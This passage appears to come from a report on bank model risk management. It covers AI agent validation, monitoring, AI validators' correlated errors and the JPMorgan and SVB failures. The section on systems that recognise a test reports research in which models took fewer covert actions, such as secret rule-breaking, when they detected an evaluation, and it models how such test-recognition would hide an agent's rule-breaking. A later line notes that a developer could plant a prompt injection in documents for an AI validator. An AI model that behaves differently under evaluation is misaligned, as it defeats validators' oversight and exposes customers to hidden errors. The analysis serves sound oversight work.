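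*LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested how consistently five models repeated their output on financial tasks, using 480 runs with 16 in each condition. At temperature zero, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) gave fully consistent output, while a model with 120 billion parameters was consistent only 12.5% of the time with the same settings. At a temperature of 0.2, the models still wrote database queries consistently, but consistency fell to between 25% and 75% when they answered questions from retrieved documents.

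The study recommends the smaller models for all regulated tasks, which seems premature. Sixteen matching runs are weak evidence of perfect consistency, since a model that deviates 17% of the time would produce 16 matching runs about 5% of the time. More importantly, a model can be consistently wrong. A small model that gives the same wrong fee in every reply is easy to audit, but it may do more harm than a large one that states the correct fee in 16 different ways.

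Repeated runs separate two kinds of error that look the same in a single run. In a test of 500 complaints, an agent might fail on the same 10 every time, or it might handle 400 correctly every time and fail on each of the other 100 about one time in ten. Its average error rate is 2% either way. A single run would reveal all 10 consistent failures, and staff could look for a cause. But it would catch only about 10 of the 100 unreliable cases and miss the rest.

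If the bank runs each complaint ten times, it has 5,000 results but still only 500 complaints. It learns more about how much the agent's results vary from run to run, but little more about complaints outside the test set. A validator who calculated a confidence interval as if the 5,000 results were independent would overstate her certainty.

### Systems that change after the test

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) observes that traditional validation assumes, mostly implicitly, that a model's outputs stay stable between reviews. That is reasonable for a credit score, because the economy may change but the formula stays the same until someone at the bank edits it. But an agent's behaviour can change with a new prompt, a supplier's update, or the replacement of a document the agent consults.

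Researchers disagree about how new this problem is. *Recursive Governance* describes traditional validation as an exercise at a single point in time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes it as continuous, because conditions drift away from the data used to build the model. The second description is closer to the guidance, since both the rescinded 2011 text and SR 26-2 make ongoing monitoring part of validation. But that monitoring is mainly meant to detect changes in customers and markets while the model stays the same. A bank can often do it quarterly, whereas an agent can itself change overnight.

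According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises in its November 2026 framework that validating a system at a single point in time may be insufficient if its outputs vary or its behaviour changes through model updates, prompts or third-party modifications. The OCC calls the relevant component "Model Risk Management Extensions", which suggests that it wants examiners to build on the existing principles. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that some of those principles may still be instructive, but that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. The adaptation depends on the potential consequences of a failure, how quickly the system changes, how much its outputs vary, and its reliance on models that a third party supplies or continuously updates.

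This is sensible, but it leaves the bank to decide how often to test. The natural answer is to rerun the test set after every known change. The validator should then compare the results case by case. Suppose the old version failed on 10 of 500 complaints and the new version fails on 10 different ones. The update has fixed 10 problems and created 10 others, but a report that gives only the 2% error rate will not show this.

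Monitoring has to catch unannounced changes. Suppose the agent answers 2,000 complaints a day, and staff review a random 50 of its replies each day, five days a week. With an error rate of 2%, they should find about five errors a week. If they raise the alarm at ten or more, about 3% of weeks will bring a false alarm. If an update doubles the error rate to 4%, they will find about ten errors a week, so the alarm will sound in only about half of the weeks. Each week the change goes undetected, about 200 more customers than before get a wrong answer. Reviewing more replies would shorten the delay but take more staff time.

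Reviewing random samples is a poor way to find rare but serious errors. If the agent sends a large refund to the wrong customer once in 50,000 replies, reviewers who read 250 replies a week would take almost four years, on average, to find one. According to Morrison Foerster's account of the framework, monitoring may address both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm. A bank can guard against such events by checking every action automatically. For example, payment software can block any refund above $50, which works regardless of why the agent tried to pay more.

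The OCC also points to rate limits, circuit breakers that halt an agent when something looks abnormal, and kill switches. The bank needs these because ordinary technical monitoring checks for outages, and an agent can keep running normally while it takes unauthorised actions, as Steptoe notes. These controls work even if nobody understands the model, but they work best for harm that a bank can define in advance; a spending cap, for example, will not stop an agent from giving a customer bad advice.

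### Systems that recognise a test

Test cases are evidence about a system only if the system treats them as it would treat real cases. Bank validators never had to state this assumption because a credit scoring formula gives an invented applicant the same score as a real one with the same income and debts. A person might cheat by submitting a special version for testing, but the formula itself can't change its behavior in response to a test.

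A language model may be able to detect that it is being tested, because its input can include clues such as suspiciously round sums, a customer with no history, or a scenario in which breaking a rule is oddly easy. It may learn to recognize these clues in training, even if developers did not program it to look for them, and its answers may then depend on whether a case looks like an evaluation.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published experiments on covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from users. They tested a training method that sharply reduced these actions. However, they also found evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they recognise an evaluation, so they could not rule out that this recognition explained part of the improvement. In one experimental training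 run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Suppose an agent undergoing validation breaks a rule in 5% of the cases it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests.

| Share of test cases the agent recognises | Rule-breaking in the test | Rule-breaking in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 5.0% |

At 20% the test is still a fair guide, but at 90% it understates the problem by a factor of ten. More test cases would only narrow the bank's confidence interval around the wrong figure. An independent validator would get the same result as the developers. Red-team tests and LLM-as-a-judge grading depend on the same assumption.

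The evidence comes from developers' experiments designed to provoke misconduct and gives little indication of how often a bank's agent would behave this way. An agent that refunds late fees may have no misbehaviour to suppress. It might just consult the fee schedule more carefully when a complaint looks like a test. A validator who sees a 0.5% error rate can't tell from the test alone whether the agent is good or recognises tests.

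She can make the tests harder to recognise by using real complaints, spelling mistakes included. To check whether this works, she can mix 100 test cases with 100 live ones and ask a language model to sort them. A score near 50% means the model is guessing, while a score of 90% means the agent may be able to spot the tests too. The score near 50% is less conclusive, since the agent may notice something the sorting model missed.

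The bank can also run the agent on live complaints while staff hold back its replies and refunds, though the agent may detect that its refunds never go through. The most direct check is to audit a random sample of the agent's dealings with real customers. If it broke the rules in 0.5% of tests but in 25 of 500 live cases (5%), the tests were misleading, whatever the cause. This audit is another form of outcomes analysis, and it exposes customers to the agent's errors while the bank collects the data. A cautious bank would therefore start the agent on a small share of complaints with a low refund cap, and raise both only if the live error rate stays close to the test rate.

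## Effective challenge by independent staff

An audit of live complaints may show that an agent breaks the rules ten times as often as it did in tests, but this finding protects nobody until someone restricts the agent. The Federal Reserve and the OCC, in their 2011 guidance (since rescinded), relied on effective challenge to turn findings into changes. They said it depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

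### Incentives, competence and influence

A validator has the right incentives if she loses nothing by rejecting a model. Suppose her bonus depends on how many loans the bank makes. Rejecting a credit score delays lending and costs her money, so she has a reason to accept weak evidence even if nobody puts pressure on her. The regulators wanted validators to have no responsibility for developing or using the model, and no stake in the verdict. They also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. That is harder than it sounds, because a bonus for each fault found will produce a lot of trivial faults, and a bonus for finishing on time will produce quick approvals. (A faulty trading-risk model passed review at JP Morgan in 2012, a case that the next section covers.)

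An honest validator who lacks competence will approve a bad model because she can't see what is wrong with it. She needs to know the business as well as the statistics. A good statistician who has never read a shopkeeper's accounts may not notice that a credit score treats December's takings as a typical month's. A loan officer would notice at once, but might not be able to check how the developers fitted the formula.

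Validators need influence so that the bank doesn't ignore their correct findings. In 2011 the regulators said that this influence comes from explicit authority, rank and the support of senior managers. They also suggested looking for cases where validation led a bank to change a model or its use. If a validation group has raised 60 serious findings in three years and the bank has never changed a model, the group probably has no influence, even if it has formal authority.

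Strength in two of the conditions does not make up for weakness in the third. Suppose a validator has a 90% chance of spotting a serious fault and a 90% chance of reporting it if she does, but the bank acts on only 10% of reports. About 8% of serious faults will lead to a change, and hiring a validator who spots every serious fault would raise that only to 9%.

The executives who complained of ignored warnings in *The loneliness of the model risk manager* clearly think influence is the weakest of the three. They may be right, but people rarely blame their own competence when others ignore their advice.

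### From a finding to a restriction

Banks commonly describe this work as having three lines of defence, which Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) sets out in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*. The first line consists of the developers and, normally, the business managers who use the model. The second is an independent validation group, and the third is internal audit, which checks the validators.

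The same paper includes an artificial credit score whose developer claims that its default estimates are acceptable, although one group of borrowers has 45 defaults where the score predicted 20. Suppose a validator finds this gap in the personal loan score, among 1,000 salaried borrowers who had been in their jobs for less than a year. (The other details here are invented.) The remaining 9,000 borrowers had 155 defaults where the score predicted 180, so the total was 200, exactly as forecast. The developers had checked only that total. The 45 defaults are unlikely to be due to luck, because with a correct score the number in a group that size would typically differ from 20 by only four or five.

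The validator first asks the developers, who know the model best. They suggest that one employer's closure caused the extra defaults. She removes that employer's 60 workers from the figures and still finds 40 defaults where the score predicted 19, so she keeps the finding and rates it as serious.

Risk-control staff send the finding and a plan to correct the model to senior management and the model's owner, the head of lending. She objects because new employees make up a tenth of her borrowers, and she would rather wait for another year of data. If the bank lends to another 1,000 new employees in that year, it can expect about 25 more defaults than it has priced for, at a cost of $250,000.

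Under the rescinded 2011 text, control staff did not need her agreement to restrict the model. They stop the bank from relying on the score alone for applicants in their first year at a job, and give the developers six months to fix the model. Until then, a loan officer has to assess each of these applicants. The bank adds the restriction to the model's inventory entry.

Three months later, an internal auditor pulls 50 loans to new employees and finds 8 that the bank made on the score alone. The auditor reports this to the board or its delegate without going through the head of lending.

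A less competent validator might have stopped checking when the totals matched. A validator whose bonus depended on lending might have accepted the story about the closed employer, and one without authority behind her would have had to wait a year.

Few small banks could staff all of this. In 2011 the regulators allowed developers and users to do some of the validation, provided that an independent party critically reviewed their work and ran additional tests. A bank could also hire consultants, but somebody inside the bank had to be able to understand and evaluate their results. Internal auditors who had helped validate models could not help assess the overall framework.

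### Why users' objections are not enough

The people who use a model often notice its faults first. The regulators thought users' questions could be healthy if they made developers explain and justify a model's design, but in the rescinded text they gave several reasons for not relying on those questions. Users may not object if a model barely affects their results, or if they expect a change to be expensive or bad for their business. They focus on what affects their own measured performance or pay. They also tend to accept results that benefit them, like the loan officers who override only rejections.

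This last habit can bias a model whose errors were balanced. Suppose a credit score makes 100 mistakes, of which 50 are rejections of good applicants and 50 are approvals of bad ones. Lending staff report 40 of the wrong rejections and 5 of the wrong approvals, and the developers fix everything reported. The score has improved by most measures, and the staff have told the truth, but 45 of the 55 remaining mistakes now push the bank towards lending too much.

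The regulators also warned that users may think a model is safe simply because its results look good for the bank. A lax credit score looks good for a while because the bank makes more loans and the bad ones take time to default.

### Independence after April 2026

SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies changed or removed much of the advice on how to achieve it.

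| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011, rescinded) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, and standing and influence |
| Who validates | Generally people with no responsibility for the model and no stake in the verdict | No such statement; conflicts of interest are a consideration |
| How to judge it | Independence by "actions and outcomes"; separate reporting lines may support it | Validation by rigour and effectiveness, rather than organisational structure |
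| Validators' pay | Tied to the quality of their reviews | No mention |
| Validators' authority | Explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate findings | Enough standing and influence to bring about change |
| Challenge from users | Useful, but partial and one-sided | Useful; no warning |

The line about organisational structure can be read as a clarification, since the regulators had already said in 2011 that independence was not an end in itself and had never insisted on a separate department. On this reading, the agencies have told banks to focus on the quality of the review rather than on which department does it. A careful colleague who works closely with the developer may find a fault that a separate department would approve. The agencies still ask for enough independence to keep reviewers objective, and they cite misaligned incentives between development and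 validation groups as an example of a conflict of interest.

It can also be read as permission to weaken independence. A bank that wants to save money could move its validators into the lending division and say their reviews are as rigorous as before. An outsider can check in minutes whom the validators report to, but may not discover that their reviews have become less rigorous until a model fails. The advice on pay is also gone, so little in the guidance would discourage the bank from doing this.

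The first reading fits the wording better, because the agencies kept the requirement for independence and most of the line about structure has a precedent in the 2011 text. The second may better predict what happens at banks that kept a separate validation group mainly to satisfy examiners. To find out which applies to her bank, a director could ask how many models it changed or restricted last year because of a validator's objection. She could also ask for two or three examples, since a count alone would reward trivial changes.

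### Reviewers who know less than the model

Competent validators for generative AI and agents are hard to hire while there is no agreed way to validate these systems. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an OCC report that lists "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving" among the difficulties of advanced AI. A more basic worry is that the system may be better at its task than the people who review it.

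A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still be useful. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 loan files into good and bad and gets 95% of them right, while an experienced reviewer gets 90% right. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 140 files, and the model will be right about 95 of those. A reviewer who overruled the model whenever they disagreed would make the results worse. But the 140 files contain 45 of the model's 50 errors, so they are well worth a closer look.

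Effective challenge works only if the reviewer reaches her own answer before she sees the model's. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists rated only about 46% of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with about 82% when it was right. For the least experienced, the figures were about 20% and 80%.

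Showing reviewers more of an opaque model's workings does not necessarily help them catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people recruited online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Those who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than those who saw only its inputs and output, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

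Both experiments tested snap judgements on single cases, so they are better evidence about staff who approve an agent's payments one at a time than about validators, who may have weeks to study a model and thousands of past results. The validator who found 45 defaults instead of 20 only had to count defaults in the right group, which did not require her to predict them better than the score did.

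Staff can challenge a system that outperforms them if outcomes are clear and arrive soon enough, or if an answer is easier to check than to produce, as when an agent claims that two sets of accounts match. They are in a much weaker position if an agent recommends entering a new market, because the outcome may take years and there is no quick way to check the recommendation.

### AI agents as validators

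A bank could try to close the gap in competence by using AI to validate AI. *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, 2025) describes two teams of agents built at the credit card company Discover, one to develop credit models and one to validate them. In the validation team, one agent compared the developers' documents with a modelling guide, another rebuilt the model to see whether it gave the same results, a third assessed its conceptual soundness, and a fourth fed it distorted inputs. Two more wrote the documentation and judged the team's work. A human expert assigned the tasks and could correct the agents.

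The researchers tried this on three public datasets. In one, of 32,581 loans, the accuracy of the developers' model fell from 93.4% to 79.1% when the validation team shifted the inputs. Its precision, the share of predicted defaults that were real, fell from 97.2% to 52.2%.

The results on credit card approvals are less reassuring. The model was about 99.9% accurate, and its most important inputs included whether the applicant owned a work phone. It performed well on distorted inputs, which the paper takes as a sign that it had captured the patterns in the data. A sceptical validator would suspect that the data contained the answer, because lenders cannot normally predict bad debts that well. Preparing the data had involved adding up each applicant's good and bad debts, and a model given those totals could work out the result almost directly.

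Okpala and colleagues report no test with planted errors, so the share of faults the agents would have caught is unknown. The researchers also checked every output by hand, which was prudent but leaves open how the agents would do alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other language models they used are now old, and current ones would probably write better code, but a newer model would not fix the design of the experiment.

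Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes a stricter test, in which an agent gets credit for detecting a fault only if ordinary software tests have missed it. The trial used six versions of an artificial credit score containing five faults, three of which ordinary tests already reported. A simple script that repeated those reports "found" three of the five faults but added nothing. When a new software test exposed a fourth fault, the unchanged script's score rose to four out of five. Another script accepted all the developer's claims, including the three false statements in the files.

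These scripts test only the scoring method, and no real agent has yet taken the test. The second script represents a realistic danger, because a validation agent has to read the developers' documents and may accept their claims as true. A dishonest developer could also add a prompt injection to the documents. With fixed costs of $100,000, running costs of $100 per validation and staff time at $150 an hour, an agent used on 20 validations would have to save 34 hours of staff time on each to break even.

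### Errors that models share

The two teams at Discover ran on the same language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo trained the credit model for the development team and tested it for the validation team, whose judge was a copy of the developers' judge given a background in risk management. Human validators with the same training as a bank's developers might share some of their misconceptions, but two copies of one language model could share almost all of them.

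To measure it, researchers have to separate shared errors from the agreement that any two good models will show. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. A standard measure of similarity is:

(observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

If the results in fact match on 91% of questions, the similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A similarity of zero would mean the models match no more often than independent ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability that each model gives to each answer.

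Goel and colleagues then had nine language models mark the answers of 39 models to hard questions, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the researchers found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers.

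*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in larger datasets. In one, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, but only by about two to seven percentage points once the researchers controlled for other factors.

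An AI judge passes a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also fails right answers that it would have got wrong, so it underrates stronger models. An AI validator may therefore be lenient with a poor model and unfair to a very good one.

The problem seems to persist in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked groups of models to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. The last column of the table shows how many independent judges each group is equivalent to, which is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) for *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*.

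| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Three leading models from three companies are thus equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Suppose a developer agent and a validator agent are each wrong in 8% of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions. If their errors were independent, the validator would repeat 64 of the developer's 800 errors and catch the other 736. With an error correlation of 0.56, it would repeat about 480 and catch only about 320. The bank would think the validator caught 92% of the developer's errors, when it caught only about 40%.

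A bank might respond by requiring the validator agent to run on a different company's model. This would help less than it seems, since Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but small models make many more errors. A majority vote of all eleven judges was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than a vote of the three leading models, at 93.3%.

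Even a different type of AI may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with two systems called decision models and finds that the errors of the two types are correlated too. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

None of these studies tested the validation of bank models, where the overlap could be larger or smaller. A bank can measure the overlap by planting 100 faults in old models and counting how many of the faults its developer agents miss are also missed by its validator agents. Until then, it should not count a second language model as an independent reviewer, especially one from the same family. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) argues that AI judges in finance should be controlled, auditable and "subordinate to the validation objective". In practice, that means prioritizing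 evidence that does not depend on a language model's opinion, such as a count of actual defaults.

### Incentives and influence when the model is opaque

An AI validator earns no bonus, which removes the most familiar reason for approving a weak model, but the people who run it still have incentives. Suppose the validator's answers vary between runs, and it approves a doubtful model one time in five. A developer who can run it five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval. The bank should deny developers access to the validator's instructions and log every run, including the rejections.

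Opacity also makes it harder for human validators to argue against a model. The validator of the personal loan score could show the head of lending that there were 45 defaults where the score had predicted 20. With an opaque model, she may only be able to say that she doesn't know why it works and can't rule out a serious fault. A manager with a sales target will reply that the validator has found nothing wrong. If validators have to prove that a model is faulty, opacity favours approval. A cautious bank would instead make the model's owner show that the model is safe enough for the proposed use.

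If an outside supplier runs the model, the validator may have no power to change it. She can report a fault, but the supplier decides whether to fix it, and the bank controls only how it uses the model. SR 26-2 does not call for effective challenge of generative or agentic AI, but the American Banker opinion article predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they challenge it.

The usual route for a finding is also slow for an agent that acts all day. If a committee takes two weeks to restrict an agent that makes 50 wrong refunds a day, the agent will make 700 more in the meantime. The bank can instead let a circuit breaker stop the refunds, and allow only someone outside the business unit to restart them. The head of lending or her equivalent then has to argue for switching the agent back on, and the validator doesn't have to argue for switching it off. (An AI that does the work of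 the executives who would hear such arguments raises a further difficulty, which a later section takes up.)

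## How oversight of models has performed in banks

Much of what outsiders know about how banks handle bad models comes from failures, because investigators publish internal bank documents after large losses. Investigations of JPMorgan Chase's losses in 2012 and Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023 produced unusually full records. SR 11-7, since rescinded, was in force both times, so both banks should have had a model inventory, independent validators and reports to the board.

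### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out and traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the office tripled the derivatives portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion of net face value in the first three months of 2012.

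The office's value-at-risk rose as well. For four days in January, the office's trades took the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Senior managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million while they waited for a new model, which an internal email predicted would cut the office's figure by 44%. The new model took effect on 27 January, and the office's reported value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, even though the traders still held the same positions.

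The bank's own task force, which reported in January 2013, found that the model's developer had never built a value-at-risk model before and had too little support. An independent review group approved the model after limited back-testing. Staff ran it by copying figures by hand from one spreadsheet to another. The reviewers had called this process "error prone", according to a summary of the task force's report in the finance magazine CFO, but the bank never automated it. The task force also found some evidence that the reviewers rushed under pressure from the Chief Investment Office and may have been more willing to overlook such flaws.

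One error was simple arithmetic. To measure how far a rate had moved, the spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so every movement measured this way was halved. A rise from 100 to 110, for example, would be measured as 4.8% (10/210) instead of 9.5% (10/105).

Smaller movements produce a lower value-at-risk, and the task force thought the error had probably lowered the figure. The error may not explain the whole fall, because the new model also used a different method and the task force could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet. A reviewer could have found the error by recalculating a single day's movement by hand.

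The bank also had a contrary estimate from a calculation it needed for capital rules, which showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The subcommittee found that a risk manager in the Chief Investment Office dismissed the result as "garbage". The subcommittee later put the actual losses at $6.2 billion or more. The close match was partly luck, since the calculation estimated a rare loss rather than the likely one, but the bank should have investigated a figure that large.

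The office also breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that a group inside the office that was supposed to test the traders' valuations was ineffective, which is partly why the bank did not detect the full losses of the first quarter. In May JPMorgan went back to the old model and then restated the office's average value-at-risk for that quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

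The directors concluded in their own review that managers had not told the board's Risk Policy Committee about the portfolio's risks in time. Their recommendations, in JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing to investors, include more systematic reporting to the committee on significant model risk, model approvals and responses to serious limit breaches, which the directors evidently had not been getting reliably. They also asked for clearer and better focused presentations, so part of the problem may have been that important facts got lost among others.

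The rescinded 2011 text required senior managers to report "significant model risk" to the board. A new model that halves a risk figure while the bank is over its limit would surely have counted as such a risk.

JPMorgan had a reason to present its failings as already fixed. Fortune (2013) reports that the bank hired no outside investigator, and Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, became co-head of the investment bank in the management changes after the losses. But outside law firms helped both the bank and the board, and the Senate subcommittee gathered its own documents and reached similar conclusions about the model. The bank also conceded early on, in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), that the office's judgement, execution and escalation in the first quarter were poor.

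### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

Silicon Valley Bank mainly served technology and life science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as young companies deposited money they had raised from investors. Its parent group had about $212 billion in assets when the bank failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review seven weeks later. In the covering letter, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". He blamed the directors for not holding senior leaders to account, and also blamed the Federal Reserve's own supervisors.

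The bank had invested much of the money in long-dated bonds. Those it intended to hold until they matured had an average duration of 6.2 years at the end of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. Duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates. When rates rise by one percentage point, a bond with a duration of 6.2 years loses roughly 6.2% of its value.

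Deposits partly offset this loss. If customers leave their money in accounts that pay almost nothing, those accounts become more valuable to the bank as market rates rise. The bank therefore has to assume how long its customers will stay. It can then estimate the change in its economic value of equity, which is the value of its assets minus the value of its debts, deposits included:

change in value ≈ −(*D*ₐ × *A* − *D*ₗ × *L*) × change in interest rates

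Here *A* and *L* are the amounts of assets and deposits, and *D*ₐ and *D*ₗ are their durations. The table applies the formula to an invented bank with $100 billion of bonds, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity. The bonds have a duration of 6.2 years, and rates rise by one percentage point.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on bonds | Offset from deposits | Net loss | Share of equity lost |
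|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $6.2 billion | $2.7 billion | $3.5 billion | 35% |
| 5 years | $6.2 billion | $4.5 billion | $1.7 billion | 17% |
| 0 (customers leave at once) | $6.2 billion | none | $6.2 billion | 62% |

If this bank's limit is 25% of equity, it can end a breach by assuming that deposits last five years instead of three, without selling a bond or finding a new depositor.

In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank similarly dealt with a breach of its limits on long-term interest rate risk by changing its assumptions about the duration of deposits. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review calls the change "counterintuitive" and says the bank had been over the limits on and off since 2017. Interest rates were rising, which normally gives customers a reason to move their money sooner. In the same period, the bank removed hedges against higher rates.

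Outsiders could not easily see the problem. Bloomberg Tax's *SVB’s 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade* reports that SVB dropped the economic value of equity from its annual report after years of publishing it voluntarily. By the end of 2022, the bank's long-term holdings had lost $15.1 billion on paper.

From July 2022, Silicon Valley Bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity tests, which estimate whether a bank would have enough cash if many depositors left. Managers arranged more funding, but too slowly, and also switched to less cautious assumptions. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the bank changed how it measured both interest rate and liquidity risk but did not fully deal with the risks themselves.

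On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. Together that was about 85% of all deposits, which meant that the true duration of much of the money was close to zero.

The bank had already bought the bonds when it changed the assumption, and it had tolerated breaches of its limits for five years without fixing the mismatch, so the change did not cause the failure by itself. But it removed a reason to act almost a year before the bank failed. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) gives more weight to the business as a whole, including its concentrated customer base, its uninsured deposits, and managers who pursued growth without adequate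 controls.

The Federal Reserve found that managers did not properly highlight the liquidity problems in their updates to the board until November 2022. It also faulted the directors, who had set risk measures that gave them only a limited view of the bank's weaknesses, and who often treated supervisors' criticisms as a compliance exercise. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

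Staff at Silicon Valley Bank who might have objected were in a weak position. In an April 2020 letter, supervisors described the bank's independent risk function as immature and short of authority, tools and resources, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's parent group). In the same letter, they rated the bank's management satisfactory.

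Supervisors found weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but at first they offered only advice. In October 2022 the bank, which had expected to gain from higher rates, told them that its interest income would fall in the fourth quarter. The next month, four months before the bank failed, they correctly identified the fault in a formal finding that its interest rate simulations were "not reliable".

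The Federal Reserve's *2023 April SVB Preface* (2023) acknowledges that its reviewers had the benefit of hindsight and less than seven weeks to work. Hindsight makes the deposit assumption stand out from hundreds of others that examiners could have questioned in 2022. Examiners had less excuse for missing the general danger, since the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes internal reports that were already highlighting interest rate risk and concentrated deposits that year.

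### Which mechanisms failed

| Mechanism | JPMorgan, 2012 | Silicon Valley Bank, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Worked: the reviewers knew about the new model | No sign of a failure in the Federal Reserve's summary |
| Validation | Failed: approval after limited back-testing, despite hand-copied spreadsheets | Failed: a weak assumption went into use, and examiners later found the simulations unreliable |
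| Challenge | Failed: reviewers worked under pressure, and some risk managers did not feel independent enough to object | Failed: the risk function lacked authority, tools and resources |
| Reporting | Failed: the board's risk committee did not hear of the portfolio's risks in time | Failed: the board had inadequate information, and its own risk measures hid weaknesses |

Better model registers would probably have made little difference at JPMorgan or Silicon Valley Bank. Validation was weak at both, but challenge and reporting seem to have mattered more, because each bank already had a result showing risk above a limit. JPMorgan's old model showed this for the office, and Silicon Valley Bank's old deposit assumption showed it for the bank. Each bank then adopted a change that lowered the figure.

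Banks sometimes have good reason to replace a model during a breach, because the breach may reveal that the old model overstates risk. A bank can allow for this by requiring staff to run the old and new versions side by side for several months and show the board both results. JPMorgan's directors would have seen $132 million next to $66 million, and any director could have asked why the numbers differed. Independent staff should also have to approve the new version before it can end a breach.

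Back-testing would have been slow to help. JPMorgan used its new model for less than four months, far short of the year that the Basel zones cover, and a back-test of how long depositors stay has little data until they start to leave.

Both banks failed to control models that their staff were able to understand. Following the spreadsheet error requires only division, and the deposit assumption takes a few minutes to explain. Opaque models, such as large machine-learning models, are likely to be harder to control. A bank that fixed its reporting and gave its validators more authority would still improve its control of both kinds.

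### Banks that gain from low estimates

Three statistical studies look across many banks for the behaviour seen in the two failures, which could be exceptions. All three use the fact that a bank usually needs less capital when its models show less risk. Capital is money from shareholders that can absorb losses, and many bankers regard it as expensive.

In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted value-at-risk exceptions at fewer than 20 very large banks from 2002 to 2012. A bank with less equity tended to have more exceptions in the following quarter, which suggests that its risk estimates had become too low when it most needed to save capital. A fall of one standard deviation in the equity ratio (a typical amount of variation in the sample) went with more than one extra exception a quarter, while a correct model at 99% coverage should produce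 only about 0.6 a quarter in total.

The exceptions at weak banks are hard to attribute to bad luck, although a market shock can both reduce a bank's equity and cause exceptions. The researchers allowed for market volatility. They also used the Basel rules, under which the penalty for exceptions starts only when a bank leaves the green zone. A bank's expected gain from a low estimate therefore changes abruptly with its recent count of exceptions, and exceptions followed that pattern. However, the sample is small and exceptions are rare.

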